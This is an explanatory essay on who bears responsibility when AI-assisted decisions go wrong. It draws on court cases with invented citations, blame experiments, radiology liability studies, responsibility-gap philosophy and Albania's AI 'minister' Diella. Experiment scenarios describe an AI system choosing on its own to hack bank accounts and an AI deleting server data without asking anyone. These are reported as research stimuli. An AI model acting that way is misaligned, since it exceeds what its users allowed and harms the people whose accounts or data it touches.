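Some documents, such as victims' statements, need no citations. In one criminal case, a police officer in Derbyshire gave a victim's statement to an AI tool and asked for a version emotional enough to bring the reader to tears and secure the heaviest sentence. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı* that appeal judges said no officer should prepare statements this way. A judge reads a victim's statement as the victim's own account of the harm. If software has rewritten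 it, the judge may give weight to feelings the victim never expressed, and can't look them up in a database as they could a citation.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has proposed that people who give witness statements in civil cases declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their evidence. This would openly raise the question of where the words came from before anyone relied on them, but it depends on witnesses answering honestly.

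### Counting the cases

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in work published by the Guardian, found at least 25 cases in 2026 in which misuse of AI affected proceedings in England and Wales, according to the Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială a inventat legi și declarații folosite în instanță*. One was a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a lawyer relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. The Bureau worked from published judgments, according to TRT Haber.

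A broader British count, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), is much higher, with 100 entries by late October. It includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones, from across the UK and over more than one year. Lee provisionally attributes 64 per cent of the entries to litigants in person (people who conduct their own cases) and 18 per cent to lawyers. The professional duties in *Ayinde* do not bind most litigants in person.

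Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps an international database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. *AI will hallucinate*, a promotional article in Legal Futures, put the total at more than 1,350 in 2026, and it has probably grown since. The article also mentions a law firm that submitted an American filing with invented citations even though it already had AI policies, training and oversight.

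All these totals count failures that someone noticed and recorded. They don't show how often people used AI, checked the output and removed the mistakes. The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = N × e × (1 − c) × d

The number of recorded cases is N × e × (1 − c) × d, where N is the number of documents prepared with AI, e is the share that contain invented material, c is the share of those that someone corrects before filing, and d is the share of the uncorrected ones that end up in a published record. Suppose lawyers and litigants prepare 10,000 documents with AI, 5 per cent contain invented material, people correct nine in ten of those, and half of the rest end up in a published record. That gives 25 recorded cases. But 1,000 documents with the same e and d and no checking would also give 25.

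For the same reason, a rising total doesn't show that people are checking less. Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025. The increase since then may reflect wider use of AI, or judges and opponents learning to look for false citations. He also suggested in the magazine Counsel that other incidents may be going unidentified or unreported. His figures also can't show whether lawyers are more careful than people who represent themselves, because nobody knows how many documents each group prepared with AI.

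Courts are also better placed than most offices to find such errors, because a party's opponent has a reason to look up its citations and anyone can search for a judgment by name. The West Midlands report had no such opponent, and its errors were discovered after someone leaked it and The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about its claims. Cooke's team then reviewed about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Nobody is likely to investigate a stopped benefit payment that thoroughly, so a false line in a claimant's file could remain unless she sees it and can show that it is wrong.

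## Whom do people blame when a decision made with AI goes wrong?

Suppose the claimant proves that she phoned the benefits office about her March earnings, so the line in her file is false. A supplier built the AI assistant, the caseworker's manager bought it, the assistant wrote the line, and the caseworker relied on it. Some people will also say the claimant should have kept a note of the call. Researchers have put cases like this to thousands of people and asked who is to blame. In some experiments, people mostly blamed the AI system, while in others they held a person more responsible because that person had worked with an AI system.

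### Two employees, or one employee and an AI system

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments in which 1,801 people read about a mistake by a two-member team processing loan applications at a bank. Some participants read that the team was two employees, others that it was an employee and an AI system. An investigation had found the team responsible, but participants weren't told which member had made the mistake. They divided 100 points of responsibility between the two members, and the table shows the average number of points the employee received.

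| Mistake | Who the employee was | Beside a colleague | Beside an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified customer finances | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans beyond customers' means | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discrimination | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Discrimination | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |

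Participants always assigned the employee more responsibility when the employee worked with an AI system, by 7 to about 13 points. (The paper gives one of the figures as both 64.6 and 65.6, and the second would make the largest gap 14.) The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference. Participants also assigned themselves more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI system, although people usually try to avoid blame.

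An employee working with an AI system can receive more of the responsibility than she would working with a colleague, but still not most of it. In the first row, participants gave themselves 48 points and the AI system 52. People also disagreed more about teams that included an AI system. In the case of the falsified finances, the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, was 22.7 for those teams and 10.8 for pairs of employees. Some people therefore probably blamed the employee heavily while others mainly blamed the AI, a difference that the averages don't show.

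Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI system as working within limits set by others, so the employee is the one who could have acted differently. When participants divided autonomy between the team members in the same way, they gave the employee about 70 points when the teammate was an AI system and 53 when it was a colleague. The researchers estimate that this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's responsibility rose in that experiment.

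They also measured mind perception by asking participants to rate how well the employee's partner could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. The AI system scored lower than a colleague, but these ratings did not predict how participants divided responsibility.

The evidence that autonomy matters and mind perception doesn't is weaker than it looks. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have been justifying an answer they had already given. They also rated autonomy and responsibility on the same kind of slider, but rated the partner's mind on a seven-point scale, and answers in the same format tend to correlate. The researchers never measured autonomy and mind perception in the same experiment, and they preregistered none of the four experiments. The main effect is more secure because it appeared in all four, though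 they all used invented stories about bank loans.

If nobody can tell whether the caseworker or the AI assistant made the mistake, her colleagues may hold her more responsible than if a colleague had written the summary instead of the assistant, and she may agree with them. She could then be an example of what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator who takes the blame for a system they hardly control.

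### Who decided to hack the bank?

People assign blame differently when they know what each party did. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American participants learned about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. The experiments varied how much of the plan came from the user. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily.

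| Who made the plan | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People mainly blamed whoever chose the crime. When the AI had chosen it, whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no further difference. Even when the AI had chosen both, the user's average blame rating was nearly halfway up the scale.

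Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to make money by hacking and the person did it, participants gave the person 87 points of blame and the AI 57. When the AI only told the person to make money, they gave the person 94 and the AI 26. In each role, participants blamed a human 20 to 40 points more than an AI system that had done the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this difference may also depend on autonomy, since a person is freer than software to refuse an instruction.

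The number of parties in the story also affected the user's blame. In one version, Carro and Lagnado added a company that had developed the AI and had either ignored its own security tests or failed to run them. Participants saw the company as a major cause of the losses. They saw the user as less of a cause than in the version without the company, especially when the AI had chosen the hacking, but their view of the AI hardly changed. Yet the version with the company said that the user had left the system unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse.

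In another version of the story, the AI system had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, the blame assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Carro and Lagnado compared these participants with those in an earlier experiment instead of assigning people to the two at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. But if the effect is real, an incident report that lists the model, the software and the supplier separately could make a caseworker look less at fault without adding any facts about her.

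### What jurors do with the AI's share of the fault

In American civil cases, jurors may have to divide fault for an accidental harm into percentages, which determine who pays. An AI system cannot be a defendant, so jurors have to assign its share to other parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases. In one, an author's unpublished manuscript leaked after an editor used an AI system to work on it. In another, an AI system deleted data from a shared server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

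The jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some fault at least once. The AI system received some fault in 97 of the 389 individual judgements (25 per cent). One juror gave it 65 per cent for deleting the data without asking anyone, and said that its deployer "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave it less, on the grounds that it was the deployer's job to teach it to keep secrets.

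Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. They call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They illustrate it with three jurors who had all first assigned 10 per cent of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. The money columns below assume a loss of 100,000 dollars and a rule under which the victim bears her own share of the loss and each of the others pays only theirs.

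| | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim receives | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Juror A moved all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer and none to the victim or user. Juror B wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", and moved 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user. Juror C added 15 points to the victim and 10 to the user, more than the AI's whole share, and the deployer ended up with less fault than when the AI system was on the list. If the user has no money, only the deployer pays the victim, who gets 25,000 dollars less under juror C's division than under juror A's.

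Juror B may not have intended to spare the deployer. When one party drops out, the others' shares have to grow to add up to 100 again, and the simplest way is to keep them in the same proportions:

expected share = 100 × first share ÷ (100 − AI's share)

This gives about 12, 47 and 41 per cent, the same as juror B's answer. By this standard only juror C shifted blame, assigning 25 per cent to the victim, 13 points more than expected, and 45 per cent to the user, 4 points more than expected.

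Nguyen and colleagues counted leakage by both standards, ignoring very small shifts. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements (73 per cent) when measured against a deployer who takes over the AI's whole share. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements (27 per cent) when measured against proportional shares. The second count omits two judgements in which the AI system had received all the fault, because the formula doesn't work for them.

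The choice between 73 and 27 per cent is partly a moral one. Someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI system as it does for its employees would use the higher figure. The lower figure assumes only that removing the AI should leave the others' relative fault unchanged, which is how American law commonly divides the share of a party that cannot pay. Both figures may also partly reflect ordinary changes of mind, because the researchers had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the list.

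Jurors who assigned fault to the AI system were hardly more likely than others to see human traits in AI. The amount of fault they assigned correlated at 0.12 with how much planning and self-control they saw in the AI systems they used, and at 0.11 with how much capacity for pain and pleasure they saw. Neither correlation differs clearly from zero, and the data rule out correlations above about 0.3. Gray, Gray and Wegner found a much stronger link between perceived agency and deserved punishment, but they compared very different characters, such as a baby and God, rather than different people's views of AI. People can consider AI systems more blameworthy than babies even if those who see the most agency in AI don't blame it the most.

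### Radiologists who disagree with an AI system

A more practical question for a doctor or an official is how others will judge her if she overrules an AI system that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI in 2025, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of the experiment's two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient sued.

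When the case didn't mention AI, just over 56 per cent of participants acting as jurors sided with the patient. That rose to nearly 75 per cent when an AI system had detected the bleeding and the radiologist hadn't. The radiologist's mistake was the same in both cases, but in the second, participants knew that the AI system had found what the radiologist missed. When the AI system had missed the bleeding too, half sided with the patient. That is slightly fewer than with no AI, but groups of about 260 people can easily differ by that much by chance.

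The radiologist fared better with participants who learned how often a scan the AI had cleared turned out to be abnormal. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, this information reduced the proportion siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect", and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it doesn't. That can't fully explain this result, because here the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Perhaps participants reasoned that the bleeding must have been hard to see if a system that rarely misses bleeding had missed it.

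An AI system's false alarm rate is more relevant when a radiologist has overruled a flag. Suppose the system flags 100 scans and 90 of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist who correctly overrules 88 of them and wrongly overrules one real warning will face a jury only over the mistake. If the jurors don't hear about the false alarms, they may think she ignored a reliable warning.

Jurors' judgments also depend on whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in Nature Health (2026), in which 282 participants considered a case with the same missed bleeding. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the paper, the patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered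 irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75 per cent of participants said the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, after the AI system had flagged it. Only 53 per cent said so when she read it both before and after seeing the flag.

That 53 per cent is close to the 56 per cent in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the extra blame for overruling an AI. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, who were asked the question in different ways. The researchers didn't examine why a second reading helped. Jurors may have thought the radiologist was more careful, or that she had reached her own conclusion and then checked it against the AI's.

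### Following the AI and following standard care

In both radiology experiments, the AI system either gave correct advice or missed the same thing as the radiologist. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) also tested cases in which a doctor followed an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. An AI system recommended either the standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Her condition worsened in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

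The sample included 248 German physicians and members of the public in Germany and the United States, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the decision to jurors. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the patient received.

| Treatment | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
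| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article gives the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

The American adults rated a decision 0.42 points more reasonable when it agreed with the AI system, whichever dose the doctor gave, and 0.29 points more reasonable when the dose was standard, whatever the AI had advised. A doctor who accepts a recommendation for standard care therefore gets both advantages. If the AI recommends something else, she can have only one, and Tacconelli and colleagues found that people judged accepting and rejecting such advice about equally reasonable.

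The German results were less consistent. Among the physicians, the AI's agreement made a clear difference only when the dose was non-standard (6.07 against 5.31), and among the German public only when it was standard (5.24 against 4.94). The physicians' result is notable because experts might be expected to care more about the treatment than about the AI's output. But the group was fairly small, and all the effects are modest. Every version averaged above the midpoint of the scale.

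The American result matches an earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues with 2,000 adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). The two experiments suggest that doctors face more legal risk when they reject ordinary advice from an AI than when they follow unusual advice. Some legal scholars had instead predicted that fear of lawsuits would stop doctors from following unusual advice.

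### The incentive to defer

Suppose an AI system flags a scan in which the radiologist sees nothing wrong. She can overrule the flag or order another test. If she orders a test and the flag was false, the patient loses time and the hospital loses money, but nobody is likely to sue her. If she overrules it and the flag was right, she may face a jury that is harder on her than if there had been no AI. Leaving aside her concern for the patient, she would be better off overruling the flag only if:

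chance of bleeding × chance of losing in court × cost of losing < her cost of ordering another test

The experiment in NEJM AI suggests that the flag raises her chance of losing from about 56 to 75 per cent. If she would otherwise order a test whenever she saw at least a 4 per cent chance of bleeding, she would now do so at about 3 per cent. This is only an illustration, since most malpractice claims settle before trial and mock jurors don't hear lawyers argue. But the direction of the effect fits what Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in the Penn State article: the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe for radiologists, and patients then face anxiety and extra tests.

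In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who used such a tool, 21 reported concern about their legal position when they overrode it. Only four said they tended to look less carefully at scans the AI had cleared, though people may not notice or admit this about themselves.

A radiologist who orders a test only to protect herself may be fairly sure that the AI's flag is false. She hasn't been misled, so this isn't automation bias in the usual sense. Training her to spot the AI's mistakes would therefore do little to change her behaviour, but telling jurors about its false alarms, or having her read the scan first, might help.

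A caseworker could face a similar choice over a fraud flag. If she overrules it and the claimant turns out to have cheated, the file shows that she ignored a warning. If she accepts a false flag, the claimant loses the payment, and the mistake may never be discovered unless the claimant appeals. These experiments did not cover benefits decisions, but a caseworker has at least as strong a reason to defer to the flag when the person harmed is less likely to complain.

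### Does bad advice excuse the person who follows it?

The radiology experiments measured what people said they would decide, whereas *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) measured how much people paid to punish others. Participants first chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offsetting scheme. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or the language model GPT-4 to make the selfish or the generous choice. In the main, preregistered experiment, 633 Americans judged these choices. To punish a choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the person who had made it.

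| Before the selfish choice, the person had read | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI system | 4.33 |
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Generous advice from an AI system | 6.03 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |

People were judged a little less harshly if they had received bad advice, and more harshly if they had ignored good advice. These effects did not differ significantly between advice from a person and advice from an AI system. Leib and colleagues had predicted that human advice would matter more, because people could shift more of the responsibility to a human adviser.

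When asked who was responsible, people assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers. On a scale from 0 (only the person who chose) to 100 (only the adviser), they gave an average of 38 after selfish human advice and 36 after selfish AI advice. This difference comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. It didn't affect punishment, and the researchers suggest it may have been too small for people to pay to punish anyone over it. They also suggest that the way responsibility was measured may matter, because people compared both parties on the scale but could punish only the one who had chosen.

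People might therefore judge a caseworker who stops a payment on an AI system's recommendation about as leniently as one who followed a colleague's. But the people judged in this experiment chose between money for themselves and money for a good cause, while a caseworker who believes a false summary gains nothing. People could judge an honest mistake differently from a selfish choice.

### Why the experiments disagree

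The bank-loan and hacking experiments seem to conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who worked with an AI system to one who worked with a colleague, while Carro and Lagnado compared a user to the AI system in the same story. People can blame an AI system more than its user and still blame that user more than they would if the user had worked with a person.

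In the hacking story, participants also knew who had chosen the crime. The loan story left this open, so they had to rely on their assumptions about who was in control. A real case may begin like the loan story and become more like the hacking story once investigators have read the logs. If the logs show that the assistant never received the page with the telephone call, people who first blamed the caseworker might blame the supplier or the office instead.

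In driving experiments, whether people blame the human or the automated system more depends on the details. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Edmond Awad and others in which people blamed a human driver more than the car's automated system when both had made mistakes. They also cite work by Franklin and others in which automated drivers received more blame than human ones.

Researchers also influence the result by deciding whom participants can blame. In the bank-loan experiments, participants could not name the manager, the supplier or the bank, so every point of blame they took from the AI system went to the employee. An office can create the same problem with a complaint form that only lets people name a member of staff.

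People may assign blame without much regard to how much the victim will be paid. When Nguyen and colleagues showed their mock jurors how each division of fault would affect compensation, few changed their minds. Some jurors learned of a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives a victim nothing if she bears at least half the fault. They moved their answers across the threshold in 3.9 per cent of judgements, compared with 2.3 per cent among jurors who had learned only of rules without one. One juror cut a victim's share of the fault from 50 to 49 per cent and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised a deployer's share from 10 to 51 per cent by assuming that it had promised to keep a manuscript safe, which the story didn't say. A combined analysis found a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victims' favour, with a likely range from almost nothing to nearly 8.

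Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study by Gabriel Lima and others, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Someone who blames the caseworker, or even the assistant, for the false line about March may still expect the office to repay the claimant.

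## Does the use of AI leave no one responsible?

In the experiments on blame, people always had someone they could blame. Some philosophers think that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. If they are right, the claimant who lost her payments over a false line might find that nobody involved, from the supplier to the caseworker, was at fault.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

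Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines, where responsibility goes to whoever had control. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and someone who uses it according to the manual accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

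Matthias's argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. Some machines learn, and then act in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control.
3. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for those actions, and nobody else is either.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the traffic by trial and error. A lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Lifts that learn this way are bound to make some errors, but the manufacturer couldn't have foreseen this one. In another example, a program diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its makers did their best to prevent missed cancers, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias sees no use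 in requiring a pathologist to check the results, since the program is meant for places without one.

Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, people don't blame the technician on Earth, and society bears the loss. Critics such as Daniel Tigard say the lift case was also an accident, and that no responsibility is missing because nobody should have to answer for it.

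The second step only partly fits the benefits office's AI assistant. Its behaviour comes from training, not from rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can look up why it produced "did not report". But staff don't usually change the model by using it, so the office can test the same version it will rely on.

Testing would show how often the assistant makes mistakes, but not which files contain them. Matthias considers such statistics useless for assigning responsibility, because they don't guarantee that a machine won't err. This standard requires too much foresight. We blame a cook who leaves chicken in a warm kitchen, even though she can't predict which customer will fall ill. Suppose the office knows that when a file contains an important phone call, its assistant leaves the call out one time in twenty. If the errors are independent, the chance that it leaves out none in 200 such files is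 less than 1 in 28,000. The manager can therefore be almost certain that some claimant will lose money, even though he can't foresee which one.

### Four gaps

In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that "responsibility gap" covers four problems, which can occur separately:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
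- In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their own part in what happened to those it affected. The caseworker may be unable to tell the claimant why she accepted the line about March.
- In a *public accountability gap*, officials can't explain a decision to citizens or to a forum such as a tribunal.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build, buy and use a system don't recognise their duties to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to carry them out. For example, nobody at the office may think that testing for omitted phone calls is part of their job.

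An office that fixes one of these problems may still have the others. If it dismisses the manager who bought the assistant, it has found someone to blame, but the tribunal still doesn't know why the payment stopped. If the supplier hands over complete logs, the office may be able to explain the decision even though nobody deserves blame for it. The active responsibility gap is the one to close first, because that can prevent the harm.

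### The decision to use the system

A common reply to Matthias is that people who deploy a system they know to be unpredictable are responsible for that choice. The manager controlled whether the office bought the assistant, whether anyone tested it, and whether a summary alone was enough to stop a payment, even though he didn't control what the assistant wrote about March.

Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but distinguishes this from responsibility for the particular delay. He also doubts that a safe alternative always exists.

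The distinction matters when the decision to deploy was a good one. Suppose caseworkers reading files unaided miss one important call in ten, and the assistant misses one in twenty. A manager who adopts it after careful tests has halved the omissions. The claimant whose call the assistant missed has still suffered a wrong decision, but it is hard to say what the manager should have done differently, and perhaps nobody deserves blame. Even then, the office can explain the decision, apologise and repay her. If the manager bought the assistant without testing it, the reply is much stronger, because he could have found out about the omissions and chose not to.

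### Organisations and too many responsible people

Another reply is that an organisation can be responsible when none of its members is. The purchasing officer may have relied on the supplier's tests, the manager on the purchasing officer, and the caseworkers on the manager. Each had some reason to trust the others, yet the office as a whole put an untested system into use. It could have prevented this by requiring someone to test every system before staff relied on it. An organisation can keep records, learn from complaints and change its procedures, so there is some point in holding it responsible even if it feels no guilt.

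Holding the organisation responsible is less satisfying to someone who wants a person to admit fault. It can also protect individuals who behaved badly, and taxpayers or other claimants may end up paying for a fine on a public office. But a claimant who wants her money back and an explanation can get both from an organisation.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. On his view, many people are responsible for the same harm, and the practical difficulty is dealing with them all. Those responsible for the false line about March might include the supplier who advertised the assistant as reliable, the manager who didn't test it and the caseworker who didn't open the call log.

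Sharing responsibility with others doesn't necessarily make a person less responsible. If two men push a car off a cliff together, neither is only half to blame. Yet people often reason as if responsibility were a fixed quantity to be divided. In the hacking experiments, participants saw users as less of a cause when the story included a careless developer. When enough parties are involved, each can blame the others, and the claimant may be no better off than if no one were responsible.

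The two diagnoses suggest different remedies. If nobody is responsible, lawmakers have to decide who should pay anyway. If many people are responsible, the claimant needs a rule about whom to approach first, and that party can then recover costs from the others. Kiener's diagnosis seems more plausible when an office buys a commercial assistant and doesn't test it, because several people could have prevented an error by doing their jobs. Matthias's is more plausible for a rare error in a system that everyone handled with care.

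### Who owes the hearer an answer?

Löhr thinks chatbots create a gap that these replies don't close. A chatbot's statement seems to give the user in particular the right to hold someone to it, but the chatbot isn't a suitable target for a complaint, and no human made the statement.

Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. The manual warns that Alexa will make mistakes for the first year or so. If it produces racist remarks, or still makes constant errors after that year, Amazon must answer for a bad product. But if it wrongly tells its owner in the first month that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it makes no sense to resent Amazon, which neither chose the sentence nor promised that every sentence would be true.

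Löhr argues that the "accident" reply doesn't work here. People can describe a lift's delay without supposing that anyone is responsible, but he thinks they can't describe a conversation without words such as "told" and "promised", which imply that someone has made a commitment. He concludes that we must either accept that chatbots don't speak at all, which would leave us with no language for what they do, or widen our notion of responsibility to include them, as he prefers.

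Neither option is as forced as Löhr suggests. People can use the vocabulary of speech loosely, as when they say that a clock "says" eight without treating the clock as committed to anything. Widening the notion of responsibility might make conversations with chatbots easier to describe, but a chatbot would still have no money to repay a claimant. An office could even misuse the wider notion by telling her to complain to the software. Löhr doesn't recommend this, and he accepts that companies keep their legal responsibilities.

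His case against *proxy assertion*, the idea that an organisation makes statements through the chatbot, depends heavily on the owner's relationship with Amazon. She bought a product that was still learning, read the warning, and shaped its later behaviour by using it. Suppose instead that a chatbot on a benefits office's website wrongly tells a claimant that she needn't report earnings below £100. She didn't buy or train the chatbot, and she went to the website for the office's answer. The office invited her to rely on the chatbot, so the office owes her in particular a correction and an explanation. "It's still learning" would be a poor excuse, as it would be for a trainee who gave her the wrong answer at the counter.

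Löhr's gap is more convincing inside the office, where the caseworker may feel that somebody has told her something even though nobody has approved the assistant's answer. But if she acts on the answer without checking it, the claimant can complain to both her and the office, and neither can pass the complaint on to the assistant.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries less that no one will be blamed than that the wrong person will be. She calls an operator who takes the blame a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technological system and the organisation behind it.

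One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the system had sent it a signal to close. They thought there was too much water in the system and reduced the emergency supply, which made the accident much worse. Many accounts stressed the operators' error, although the control panel was misleading and their training hadn't prepared them for such a failure.

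Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because the autopilot normally did it. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the system had made those mistakes more likely by doing the routine flying and disconnecting when conditions became difficult.

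An operator who is partly at fault can still take too much of the blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Löhr recounts that the human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. The driver was supposed to watch the road, and police found that she had been streaming a television programme. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to supervise a car that mostly drove itself, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

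An attempt to close a responsibility gap can also create a moral crumple zone. If an office worries that nobody is responsible for its summaries, it may require the caseworker to sign each one. If she doesn't have time to read the files, she becomes responsible for summaries she has no control over, which is the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

The phrase "the AI decided" can protect the same people as blaming the operator does, although its effect is different. Freire and colleagues suggest the term *agentic tool* for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, although people set its goals and limits. Writers can use the term to acknowledge that nobody approved a particular action without implying that the system is morally responsible for it. An incident report could replace "the AI stopped the payment" with "the office set the software to suspend claims with unreported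 income, and nobody reviewed this one", so that readers know which two choices to ask about.

### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and take charge of public procurement. Until then, Diella had been an assistant on the government's website for public services. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Rama promised public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him explaining that technology has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins".

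The government presented Diella as a minister, but the decrees made a human answerable for it. Under the presidential decree of 12 September, in AI World's translation, Rama "also exercises the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning of the Virtual Minister". The decree that appointed the cabinet three days later contained a similar provision, and DW found no entry for Diella among the 16 cabinet members. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons.

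On 18 September Rama had a video shown in parliament in which Diella's avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Löhr's dilemma poses little difficulty here, because the prime minister used his government's time in parliament to show the video. The government therefore made the claim, whatever happened inside the software.

Some members of the public associated the office with another human being, the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses. Bisha had agreed to their use for the website's assistant but says she never agreed to a ministerial role. She sued for a million euros. Ta Nea quotes her complaint that people now call her Diella and think she is a government minister. In early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's case to continue.

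Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament also asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees about Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. They found nothing in the decrees that made it a member of the government.

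24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court also said using a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace a public power. Responsibility for anything an authority does through AI therefore stays with the body or official that legally holds the power. Under this ruling, a government cannot transfer responsibility to software by giving it a title.

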